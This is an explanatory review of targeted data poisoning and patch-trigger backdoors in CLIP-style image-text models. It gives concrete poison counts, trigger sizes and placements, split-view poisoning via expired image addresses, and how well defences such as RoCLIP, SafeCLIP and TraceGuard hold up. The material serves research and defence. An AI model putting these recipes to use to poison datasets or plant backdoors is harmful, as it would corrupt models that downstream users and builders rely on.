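# Targeted poisoning and backdoors in contrastive image-text pretraining

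## How image-text models are trained and what it means to poison one

Contrastive image-text pretraining trains neural networks to relate pictures to words, using very large numbers of captioned images from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Nobody reviews that many pairs one by one. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting a few chosen pairs in the collection, so that the resulting model makes an error of the attacker's choosing but otherwise works normally.

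### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. A CLIP-style model has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce vectors of the same length, which makes it possible to compare a picture directly with a sentence. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

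Training proceeds in batches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs each. The encoders embed every image and every caption in the batch, which gives a square table of about a billion cosine similarities, and only the 32,768 entries on its diagonal belong to pairs that actually occurred together. The contrastive loss falls as the diagonal entries rise and the others sink:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
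$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number learned during training. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ out of all $N$ captions. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both matching images to captions and matching captions to images.

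The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes a caption's probability. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01, because lower values made training unstable. A caption whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable when $\tau$ is 0.07, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\tau$ is 0.01.

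This formula treats every image and caption paired in the training data as a match, whether or not the caption is true. A photograph of a dog with a caption about an aeroplane is treated the same way as a correctly captioned one.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, proposed a widely used alternative named SigLIP. It treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question:

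$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}
$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 when image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and −1 when they do not. The learned scale $t$ plays the same role as $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned bias. Because mismatches vastly outnumber matches, Zhai and colleagues started $b$ at −10, which gives an untrained model with cosines near zero a match probability of roughly one in 22,000. Unlike CLIP's loss, SigLIP's does not make the captions in a batch compete for a fixed total of probability. The sigmoid version did clearly better with batches below about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed as batches grew. Both losses treat the image-caption pairings in the training data as correct.

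Both losses are in current use. *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces an encoder from the company Mistral, keeps CLIP's symmetric loss and trains on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs, with about 150,000 pairs in each step.

### Classification, probes and search

Suppose a user wants to sort pictures into cats and dogs. The text encoder embeds "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", the image encoder embeds the picture, and the picture is given the label whose description has the closer embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the user needs no labelled examples. With made-up cosine similarities of 0.27 for the cat and 0.21 for the dog, the label is "cat", and at a temperature of 0.01 the model gives it a probability of 99.8%. Now suppose an attacker has shifted the embedding of this one picture so that the similarities are 0.22 for the cat and 0.26 for the dog.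 The label becomes "dog" with a probability of 98%, although each similarity changed by only 0.05 and the embeddings of all other cat pictures may be unchanged.

CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy in this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. For this result, Radford and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 80 phrasings per class. Those phrasings are public, and some published attacks use them to write poisoned captions. Users of SigLIP usually convert its scores to class probabilities as they would with CLIP, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes, so the cat-and-dog example also applies to SigLIP.

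A linear probe classifies images without using the text encoder. The user runs labelled images through the unchanged image encoder and fits a linear classifier to the embeddings. On ImageNet this raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. The probe is a useful check when studying poisoning because its labels are correct and come from the user. If a probe still misclassifies the attacked picture, the fault lies in the image embedding. An attack that only displaced the text embeddings could succeed in zero-shot classification without affecting the probe.

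The third use is text-to-image retrieval. A search engine stores the embeddings of its images, embeds the user's query and returns the nearest images, closest first. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, measured attacks on this kind of search with two metrics. Hit@k is the share of queries for which the attacker's target appears among the first k results. If an aeroplane picture appears in the top five for 60 of 100 queries about sheep, Hit@5 is 0.60. MinRank is the best position that any target image reaches, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

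All of these uses were current in 2025 and 2026, and the image encoders also serve as components of larger systems. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, presented their encoders for classification, retrieval and use as the visual part of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *Clipstral* adds video search and the removal of near-duplicates from image collections, and *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) lists object detection, segmentation and image generation among the tasks that draw on CLIP. Builders often leave the encoder unchanged. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, assembled 210 vision-language models from 70 vision encoders and trained only the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder. The navigation system in *Anticipate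 Before Acting* (2026) also uses an unmodified SigLIP encoder. A fault in such an encoder would pass into the larger system, because the encoder gets no further training that might remove it.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of attacker

Carlini and Terzis (2021) applied two older attacks to CLIP-style models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. In targeted poisoning, the attacker adds training pairs so that the model assigns one chosen input to a chosen class. In their experiments, this sometimes took only three pairs among three million. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to assign the chosen class to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner. Triggers can also be faint patterns spread over the whole image, or words and phrases in a text.

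The main measure for both targeted poisoning and backdoors is the attack success rate. A targeted attack either succeeds or fails on each target, so researchers must repeat it over many targets or models to calculate a rate. With a backdoor, they can train one model and test it on thousands of triggered images. A rate of 50% may therefore mean that half of the targeted attacks worked, or that one backdoored model fails on half of its triggered inputs. Researchers also report clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked, because a large drop there would alert the model's owner.

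The caption in a poisoned pair can be false or accurate. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tests both kinds, with 1,500 images per attack and "banana" as the target class. For the mismatched-caption attacks (often called "dirty-label"), the researchers put a trigger on random images and replaced their captions with one for a banana. For the matched-caption attack ("clean-label"), they put the trigger only on images whose captions already mentioned a banana. A careful reader could spot a mismatched pair by comparing the image with its caption, but the only thing wrong with a matched pair is the trigger on the image.

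How much an attacker can do depends on what they control. Carlini and Terzis assumed an attacker who controls both image and caption, for instance by publishing captioned pictures online and waiting for a crawler to collect them. This attacker can pair any picture with any text but cannot be sure that the pairs will end up in a dataset.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who takes over a web address already listed in a published dataset and so controls only the image. The caption remains as originally recorded, so the attacker must rely on captions that happen to suit the attack, but the image's place in the dataset is certain.

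In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who changes only the captions. The attacker rewrites them either to tie one picture to a false class or to plant a trigger word or sentence that takes effect when it later appears in a text input. They argue that websites crop and compress images, which can destroy a visual trigger, whereas text is copied unchanged. In practice, someone who can write a caption can usually choose the picture too, so the restriction seems most useful as a test of how much the text can do by itself.

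All of these attackers control only data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from attackers who control training and can alter the loss function as well as the data before offering the finished model for download. The victim then never sees the training set, so cannot filter it. A high success rate for an attacker who controls training is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with a few bad pairs on the web.

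### The datasets

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026), so outside researchers cannot repeat the original training with poison added. They use public datasets instead, three of which recur in the literature on poisoning.

To build Google's Conceptual Captions dataset, also called CC3M, Sharma and Soricut (2018) started with about a billion English web pages containing over five billion candidate images. They used each image's alt-text, the short description that a website's author can attach to it, as its caption. Automatic filters rejected 99.94% of the candidates. Software then replaced proper names with general words, so that a named actress became "actor". Human raters judged about 90% of the resulting captions to be good.

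*YFCC100M* (2015) describes the source of the YFCC subset, a collection of 99.2 million photographs that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. OpenAI kept only the photographs with a title or description in natural English, about 15% of the collection. Many of the rest had camera file names as titles.

LAION-400M is much closer in size to CLIP's training data. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built it from images and alt-text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used CLIP to filter the pairs, discarding any whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3.

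| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the captions | Poisoned pairs at a rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3,318,333 | Alt-text, heavily filtered and edited | about 330 |
| YFCC subset | 14,829,396 | Flickr titles and descriptions | about 1,480 |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | Alt-text, filtered with CLIP | about 41,300 |

The exact figure for CC3M is for the training set and comes from the dataset's page, Google's *Conceptual Captions*. The figure for the YFCC subset comes from OpenAI's *The YFCC100M Subset*.

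CC3M and LAION-400M, like many web datasets, list image addresses and captions but do not contain the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues attribute this practice to storage costs, privacy and copyright; the images of LAION-5B, a successor to LAION-400M with over five billion entries, would fill several hundred terabytes. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was made, and an address may serve a different image by then. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this by deliberately changing the image at an address after the list was made. LAION's similarity filter does not prevent this, because it ran on the images as they were at the time of collection.

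### Poison count, poison rate and the starting point

The poison count is the number of poisoned pairs, $M$, and the poison rate is their share of the whole training set, $M/(M+N)$, where $N$ is the number of clean pairs. The same count gives a much lower rate in a larger dataset. Yang, He and colleagues used 125 poisoned pairs in one of their experiments, which was 0.08% of a small dataset but would be about 0.004% of CC3M and 0.00003% of LAION-400M. The count better reflects the attacker's effort, because the attacker has to get each pair into the dataset, while the rate measures how thinly the poison is spread.

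How often the model encounters a poisoned pair also depends on how many times training goes through the data, which neither number reflects. CLIP went through its data 32 times. Clipstral trained for 370,000 steps and saw about 55 billion pairs, counting repeats, which is about seven times the size of its pool.

Experiments also differ in where training starts. Carlini and Terzis trained their models from scratch, with the poison present throughout. This imitates a poisoned web crawl more faithfully, but it takes a lot of compute. The largest of CLIP's vision transformers took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, and measuring a single attack success rate may require dozens of training runs, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from CC3M. Fine-tuning, in which researchers continue training a finished model on a smaller dataset, takes less compute. Yang and colleagues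 trained OpenAI's released CLIP for ten more passes over their poisoned data.

Results from the two settings are not interchangeable. In fine-tuning, the poison tends to be a larger share of the data, and no long period of clean training follows to weaken its effect. But the model already has settled embeddings for sheep and aeroplanes, which the poison must overturn with small adjustments. The attacker's access also differs. One of the datasets in that study was COCO, whose captions were written by paid annotators, and it is hard to see how an outsider would have added 1,420 false pairs to it. The experiment makes more sense as a model of a company that fine-tunes on material from the open web.

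## Targeted misclassification with three poisoned pairs in three million

In the targeted attack of Carlini and Terzis, the attacker picks one image and one wrong class, such as a photograph of a dog and the class "basketball". Every poisoned pair contains that same photograph with a different caption about basketball. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers had long used the same idea. Carlini and Terzis say their attack needed no new technique, and their contribution was to measure how few poisoned pairs it takes.

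### Why the captions vary

Carlini and Terzis describe two sources of captions. The first is the training dataset, which they searched for captions containing the name of the wrong class. Some of these captions described a different object, such as a basketball hoop on the side of a rural house, but the attack still worked because most of them fit the class. The second source is OpenAI's 80 public phrasings, such as "a photo of a basketball". An attacker who uses these assumes that the user will classify images with the same phrasings.

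The captions vary because a CLIP-style model can fit a false pair either by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's or by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's. Only the first helps the attacker. With the second, the model would still recognise the dog as a dog and would only learn an odd meaning for one caption. Ordinary classifiers don't have this problem because their list of labels is fixed, so training on a mislabelled image can only change how the model treats the image.

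A simplified calculation shows why variety favours moving the image. Let $u$ be the embedding of the target image and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ the embeddings of the $M$ poisoned captions, all of length 1. Training on the poisoned pairs raises their total similarity,

$$
S = \sum_{k=1}^{M} u \cdot v_k .
$$

The gradient of $S$, the direction of its steepest increase, is $v_1 + \dots + v_M$ for the image and $u$ for each caption. Captions about basketball have similar embeddings, so the $M$ pushes on the image largely add up, and the image is pushed harder than any one caption. If the attacker repeated a single caption $M$ times, the image and the caption would be pushed equally hard. Carlini and Terzis make the same point informally, saying that the model could change the embedding of every caption in the set, but changing one image is simpler. The gradient calculation treats embeddings as free to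 move, but training adjusts the encoders' weights, which all images or all captions share.

A later study of memorisation in CLIP, *Captured by Captions* (2025), suggests that the difficulty is real. It reports that models memorise mis-captioned pairs more than almost any others, and that the text encoder contributes more to memorisation than the image encoder. Ordinary captioning errors on the web usually involve one image and one caption, so they lack the imbalance that the attacker deliberately creates.

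### The experiment

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M, with a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) as the image encoder. They made 30 passes through the data in batches of 1,024 pairs. For each attack, they picked a random target image from CC3M's validation set, which is separate from the training data, and a random wrong class from ImageNet's 1,000. They then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs.

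The experiment involved training 32 models, at roughly 100 GPU-hours each, and counting the share that assigned the target image to the chosen class. One model can be attacked on several images at once, so the same 32 models covered the whole range of poison counts. Each model's training data therefore probably contained more poisoned pairs in total than the count for any one target, although attacks on unrelated images should do little to help each other.

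With three poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded on about 13 of 32 models, or 40%, under zero-shot classification. The intended wrong class was chosen at random from 1,000, so an unpoisoned model would predict it about 0.1% of the time, however good or bad the model was. With only 32 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 26% to 58%, but even the lower bound is about 260 times the chance rate. Carlini and Terzis also ran the attack on the larger YFCC subset, where it was only somewhat harder.

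Poison makes up very little of the training. Three pairs, each used once in each of 30 passes, give 90 exposures. Three million pairs in batches of 1,024 take about 2,930 training steps per pass, or about 88,000 in all. At most 90 of those steps, about 0.1%, include poison for this target, and the poisoned pair is usually the only one in its batch of 1,024. But the target image came from outside the training set, so no correctly captioned copy of it should have competed with the three poisoned pairs. Clean pairs could affect the image's embedding only indirectly, through what the model learned from similar images.

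Carlini and Terzis also fitted linear probes on the embeddings of 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, about 50 per class. A probe misclassified the target image if and only if zero-shot classification did. Since a probe does not use the text encoder, this is the best evidence that the attack moves the image's embedding rather than those of the captions. It also shows that the attack can work even when the user's wording does not match the attacker's captions.

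### What the attacker must know in advance

None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one, so the owner would have no reason to suspect an attack. This also means that the attacker gained control over only one image. The attacker must have that exact image before training begins. Planting one photograph of a person probably would not make the model misclassify a different photograph of the same person, though Carlini and Terzis did not test this. The attack is therefore much better suited to pictures that circulate unchanged, such as a logo or a well-known press photograph, than to new pictures from a camera. But a well-known picture may already be in the training data with many true captions, and the experiment did not test whether poisoned captions could compete with them.

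The attacker also does not control how people use the model. If the user's list of classes does not include basketball, the dog image's embedding may still be in the wrong place, but the label it receives depends on chance.

The models in these experiments are also much weaker than the ones people use. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the attack, their ResNet-50 model classified 16.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. A model this weak mislabels most images even without poisoning, so a wrong label is little evidence that the attack worked unless it is the label the attacker chose.

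Carlini and Terzis compare their result with Carlini's earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. That attack needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share 1,000 times larger. Part of the difference arises because the earlier attacker could add only unlabelled images and had to influence the labels the model assigned to them, while someone who adds captioned images to a web dataset can write the false description directly. The difference therefore reflects the lack of human review in web datasets as much as it reflects contrastive learning.

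### Later replications

Most replications come from researchers who were testing defences and needed an undefended model for comparison. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) attacked 16 images in a single model to avoid training 32 models. They trained it on one million pairs from CC3M and gave each target image 50 false captions. The model misclassified 15 of the 16 images (93.75%) as intended. With 512 captions per image, every attack succeeded. This design takes much less compute, but it cannot show how much the result varies between training runs.

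The same three researchers tested a second defence in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024), again with 16 target images. They set the poison rate at 0.05%, which is about 1,500 pairs for CC3M. It is unclear whether the 16 targets shared those pairs. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 93.75% of the targets with CC3M, and on 62.5% with COCO and with Visual Genome, another set of photographs described by people.

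Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs because many image addresses had expired. They poisoned 0.01% of these, about 230 pairs, to make the model classify one random image as a banana. The attack worked with both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the newer type of image encoder. They report a 100% success rate, but they tested only one target image, so this means one success per encoder.

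| Experiment | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per target | Targets | Success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million (CC3M) | 3 | 32 models | 40% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million (from CC3M) | 50 | 16 images | 93.75% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | 3 million (CC3M) | about 94 if shared, 1,500 if not | 16 images | 93.75% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million (from CC3M) | about 230 | 1 image, 2 encoders | 2 of 2 |
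| Yao and colleagues, ordinary captions | 1 million (from CC3M) | 35 | 24 images | 62.5% |
| Yao and colleagues, selected captions | 1 million (from CC3M) | 35 | 24 images | 95.83% |

There are fewer independent replications than papers reporting the result. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, report a 93.75% attack success rate for an undefended model trained on one million CC3M pairs, as do both papers by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman. All three papers also report the same ImageNet accuracy for that model, 9.6% zero-shot and 22.2% with a linear probe, even though they describe training runs of different lengths. The most likely explanation is that the later papers reused an earlier result. Zhang and colleagues seem to have run new attacks on COCO and Visual Genome, with success rates of 68.75%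 and 75%. But they give the poison rate as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another, so these figures are weak evidence of how much poison is needed.

The experiment by Yao and colleagues is more informative because it varies the captions while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. With ordinary captions taken from a dataset, 15 of 24 attacks succeeded, compared with 23 of 24 when the captions were chosen and rewritten so that their incidental details also suited the wrong class. Carlini and Terzis were right that an attack can survive some badly fitting captions, but such captions evidently make attacks less likely to succeed. Good captions can also be scarce. Yao and colleagues found that in a collection of one million pairs, more than half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than 30 usable captions.

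These studies confirm that the attack works, mostly with dozens or hundreds of poisoned pairs per image. The 40% rate at three pairs in three million still comes only from the original 32 models.

### How quickly it works, and what reduces it

The model learns the false association early in training. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that, with 0.01% of the data poisoned, the image-caption similarities of poisoned pairs were indistinguishable from those of clean pairs after one pass. The model had fitted the false pairs by then, but this doesn't show that it already misclassified the targets. Yao and colleagues measured misclassification and found that about half of their attacks succeeded by the second of ten passes. A defence that starts looking for suspicious pairs later in training may therefore be too late.

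Ordinary data augmentation, which randomly crops and recolours images and makes small edits to captions, weakens the attack considerably. In a small test with 100,000 training pairs and 15 poisoned ones, Yang and colleagues found that it cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 12.5%. Their full 2023 defence, RoCLIP, also periodically matches each image with the most similar caption in a random pool instead of its own. In the main experiment, this lowered the success rate from 93.75% to 12.5%. Their 2024 defence, SafeCLIP, first trains the two encoders separately, then applies the image-text loss only to pairs whose image and caption already seem to match, gradually adding more pairs. It lowered the rate to 0% on every dataset they tried.

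Yao and colleagues did not fully replicate those results when they tested RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP on CC3M data. Attacks with ordinary captions still succeeded 25% to 46% of the time, and attacks with captions they had selected succeeded 64% to 75%. They trained for only ten passes, which may have put SafeCLIP at a disadvantage, since its developers used 48.

Another approach is to remove the poisoned pairs before training. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for groups of pairs that share wording and whose images and captions have unusually different neighbours. Across 19 attack set-ups, including backdoors and attacks on other kinds of image-text model, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, which would be about 160,000 clean pairs in a dataset of three million. It also failed against some attackers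 who knew how it worked. Very small attacks would probably be hard for it to detect, because three pairs contain little repetition. Even a large attack might leave enough poisoned pairs to work. If the filter missed 1.6% of the 230 pairs that Huang and colleagues used, about four would remain.

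## A small patch as a backdoor: 300 poisoned images in Conceptual Captions

An attacker who pairs one photograph with false captions gains control of only that photograph. Carlini and Terzis also tested a backdoor, which should work on any image. They placed the same checkerboard patch on many different images and gave each one a caption about the target class. The patch was 16 by 16 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, about 0.5% of the area. All the captions came from the training dataset rather than from OpenAI's public phrasings.

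A backdoor attacker must add the patch to an image before the model processes it, but doesn't need to have that image before training. Adding the patch is easy for someone who uploads pictures to a website that screens them with a CLIP-style model, but much harder for someone who wants the model to misclassify a stranger's photograph.

The attack succeeded about 50% of the time under zero-shot classification with 300 of CC3M's three million images poisoned, a poison rate of 0.01%. Later attacks with other triggers came close to 100% at the same poison rate. Carlini and Terzis compare their result with earlier backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, which typically required poisoning about 1% of the training data. That would be 30,000 images in CC3M and four million in the dataset OpenAI used for CLIP.

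Carlini and Terzis give the lowest poison rate in this experiment as 0.0005%, which appears to be a misprint for 0.005%. A rate of 0.0005% would mean 15 poisoned images out of three million, but the caption of the accompanying graph gives a range of 150 to 1,500. An early version of the paper's abstract also equates 150 images with 0.005%.

### Why a backdoor takes about 100 times as many pairs

The targeted attack reached a 40% success rate with three poisoned pairs, while the backdoor needed 300 for a similar rate. The main reason is that the backdoor's poisoned images share only the patch, whereas in the targeted attack the model can fit every poisoned pair by moving one image's embedding. The model could fit each backdoor pair by memorising the individual photograph, but then a new photograph with the patch would still get its normal embedding. The backdoor works only if the model learns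 to respond to the patch and ignore the rest of the image.

A linear encoder gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the encoder describes each image by a list of features $\phi$ and multiplies that list by a matrix of weights to get the embedding. One training step of size $\eta$ on $M$ poisoned pairs, with image features $\phi_k$ and caption embeddings $v_k$, changes the embedding of any image with features $\phi$ by

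$$
\Delta f = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{M} (\phi_k \cdot \phi)\, v_k .
$$

Each poisoned pair therefore pushes a new image towards the pair's caption in proportion to how many features the new image shares with the poisoned one. In the targeted attack the two images are identical, so each push has strength $|\phi|^2$. In the backdoor attack, a patched photograph has features $p + c_k$, where $p$ comes from the patch and $c_k$ from the photograph. If the patch's features are unrelated to the photograph's, the push on a new patched photograph with content $c$ has strength $|p|^2 + c_k \cdot c$. The second term averages roughly zero over many unrelated photographs, which leaves $|p|^2$. If the patch contributes 1% of the squared length of the feature list, the attacker needs 100 times as many pairs to match the total push of the targeted attack.

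Real encoders are not linear, and they learn their features during training, so the match with the observed factor of 100 is a coincidence that depends on the choice of 1%. The calculation also leaves out the clean pairs. Photographs of dogs with true captions keep training the model to respond to dogs, and the patch has to outweigh that response when it is added to a photograph of a dog. Clean pairs don't train the model to associate the patch with anything else, because the patch appears only in the poisoned pairs.

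Yang and colleagues, who developed the RoCLIP defence, argue that clean pairs from the same category resemble each other, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up to a large update to the model. The gradients of poisoned pairs do not align with those of clean pairs, so the clean pairs do not reinforce them. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned pairs can reinforce each other only through the patch and the wording of the captions.

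The results fit the idea that a backdoor depends on many consistent exposures. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 78% of the time, less often than the targeted attack. RoCLIP stopped the backdoor completely and all but two of the 16 targeted attacks, though 16 attacks are too few to conclude much from this difference.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, examined where in the model the response to a trigger arises. They split each image embedding into contributions from regions of the image and components of the network. Small local patches mainly affected the attention heads, the components that control how much each region contributes to the result. One would expect this if the model had learned to favour the patch over everything else. Carlini and Terzis used a ResNet-50, which consists mainly of convolutions, so the mechanism in their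 models may have differed.

### The backdoor z-score

Measuring backdoor success rates takes a lot of compute. The rates varied so much between models that averaging 32 models per data point still left wide margins of error. Each backdoor also needed its own model, and a single graph of success rates took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. Carlini and Terzis therefore introduced another measure, the backdoor z-score, for their remaining experiments and trained only eight models per data point.

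The z-score measures how much more similar two random images become when both carry the patch:

$$
z = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[f(u \oplus b)\cdot f(v \oplus b)\right] - \operatorname{mean}\left[f(u)\cdot f(v)\right]}{\operatorname{sd}\left[f(u)\cdot f(v)\right]}
$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are random images, $f$ is the image encoder, $u \oplus b$ is image $u$ with the patch $b$ on it, and the dot product is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The denominator is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. A z-score of 0 means the patch does not make images more alike.

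In a model trained on data that was 0.01% poisoned, pairs of ordinary images had a mean similarity of 0.1 and pairs of patched images had a mean similarity of 0.78. The difference is about five standard deviations. The similarities of ordinary pairs closely followed a normal distribution, in which only about one pair in 3.5 million would be that far above the mean.

When embeddings have length 1, their mean pairwise similarity equals the share of their squared length that they have in common. This share is about 10% for ordinary images and 78% for patched images. Adding the patch therefore reduces the share that depends on what the photograph shows from about 90% to 22%.

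The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, not the standard deviation as above, but the reported numbers fit only the standard deviation. If a difference of 0.68 is five standard deviations, the standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance about 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give a z-score of about 37, but Carlini and Terzis report scores between 5.1 and 5.9 for their full-size models. Those scores are near the maximum of about 6.6 for a model with these values, since similarity cannot exceed 1.

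The discrepancy matters for comparisons with later work. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) adapted the z-score to measure backdoors that an attacker who controls training plants in the text encoders of image generators. It uses the variance, as in the printed formula, and reports a baseline score of about 102. The average similarity of a large set of embeddings cannot fall noticeably below 0, so the trigger can raise it by at most about 1. A score of 102 therefore corresponds to at most about ten standard deviations, and does not mean that the backdoor is 20 times stronger than the earlier one.

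The z-score also measures attack success less directly than Carlini and Terzis suggest, and is best read as a measure of whether the model has learned the patch. They found that the probability of two images having the same label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings, and concluded that the z-score directly measures the attack success rate. But the formula includes neither the captions nor the target class. A model that gave all patched images nearly the same embedding, far from any caption about basketball, would have a high z-score even if it never labelled one of them "basketball". At the poison rate that produced a similarity of 0.78, the attack succeeded only about 50% of the time. Some of the closely grouped images may have missed the target class, although differences between models could also explain the gap.

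### Fixed and random placement

Carlini and Terzis used the z-score to measure the effect of varying the patch's position and size, the dataset size, and the model size. For the placement experiment, they trained 80 models, eight for each combination of five poison rates (from 75 to 1,500 poisoned images) and two placements. The patch was either always in the upper left corner or at a random position in each image. They tested every model with both placements.

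With few poisoned images, a patch in a fixed position was easier to learn than one placed at random, as the researchers had expected. With 75 images, fixed placement gave a z-score of 2.5 when the patch was in the same corner at test time, and a lower score when it was elsewhere. Random placement gave a score close to zero. A 16-by-16 patch has 43,681 possible positions in an image of this size, so 75 randomly placed patches would rarely share one. The model had to recognise the pattern wherever it appeared, and 75 examples were too few for that.

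At about 300 poisoned images, the randomly placed backdoor overtook the fixed-corner one. Adding more poison made the randomly placed backdoor much stronger but improved the fixed-corner one only slightly. The randomly placed backdoor also worked equally well wherever the patch appeared at test time. Carlini and Terzis call this surprising and do not explain it. Varying the position may force the model to learn the checkerboard itself, whereas a model trained with the patch always in the corner can rely partly on its position. A backdoor that works in any position would also be more useful outside the laboratory, where software often crops images before a model processes them.

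With 75 poisoned images, the same patch in the same dataset had either a measurable effect or almost none, depending only on where it was placed. This makes it hard to give a single figure for how much poison a backdoor needs.

### How small the patch can be

The patch-size experiment used 75 poisoned images, or 0.0025% of the dataset. Placing the patch randomly has almost no effect at that rate, so the patches were presumably in a fixed position.

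| Patch size in pixels | Share of the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 0.008% | No effective backdoor |
| 4 by 4 | 0.03% | The backdoor begins to work |
| 16 by 16 | 0.5% | Significantly stronger |
| 32 by 32 | 2% | No better, possibly weaker |

A 4-by-4 patch covers only 16 of about 50,000 pixels, so a person scrolling through a dataset could easily miss it. The 2-by-2 patch may have failed because a ResNet-50 reduces an image's resolution to a quarter in each direction within its first few layers, so a 2-by-2 pattern mostly blends into its surroundings. Carlini and Terzis did not test this explanation. They also did not repeat the experiment with more poisoned images, so the result does not establish 4 by 4 as a general lower limit. A model trained on 1,500 poisoned examples might learn a smaller patch.

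The lack of any gain beyond 16 by 16 is harder to interpret. It suggests that the backdoor's strength does not depend simply on how much of the image the patch covers, since a 32-by-32 patch covers four times as much. Perhaps a 16-by-16 checkerboard is already so distinctive that a larger one adds nothing. With eight models per size, the possible decline at 32 by 32 could be chance.

### Zero-shot classification and linear probes can disagree

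Carlini and Terzis also report that a backdoor can work under zero-shot classification but fail under a linear probe on the same model. They don't explain why, and they didn't see this difference in their targeted attacks.

One possible explanation is that the text encoder absorbs part of the change. The targeted attack pairs one image with many captions, which favours moving the image embedding. The backdoor attack uses as many images as captions, and all the images share the patch while all the captions share the class name. The model could therefore bring them together by moving the embeddings of basketball captions towards those of patched images. Genuine basketball captions in the clean data should limit that movement but may not prevent it. A shift in the caption embeddings would not affect a probe.

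Alternatively, the image embeddings may move, but the probe may be less sensitive to the movement. Training on the poisoned pairs pulls the embeddings of patched images towards those of captions about the target class, and zero-shot classification compares images with similar text embeddings. A probe learns to recognise each class from clean photographs instead, and the patch may not move image embeddings in the direction the probe associates with basketball.

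Swapping encoders between a clean and a backdoored model can distinguish between the two explanations. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) did this with its own reproduction of the attack, tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The backdoored image encoder with a clean text encoder gave the target class 99.99% of the time. A clean image encoder with the backdoored text encoder did so 9.94% of the time, about chance for ten classes. The fault was therefore entirely in the image encoder. Classifiers trained on that encoder's embeddings were also wrong almost every time, so the gap did not reappear.

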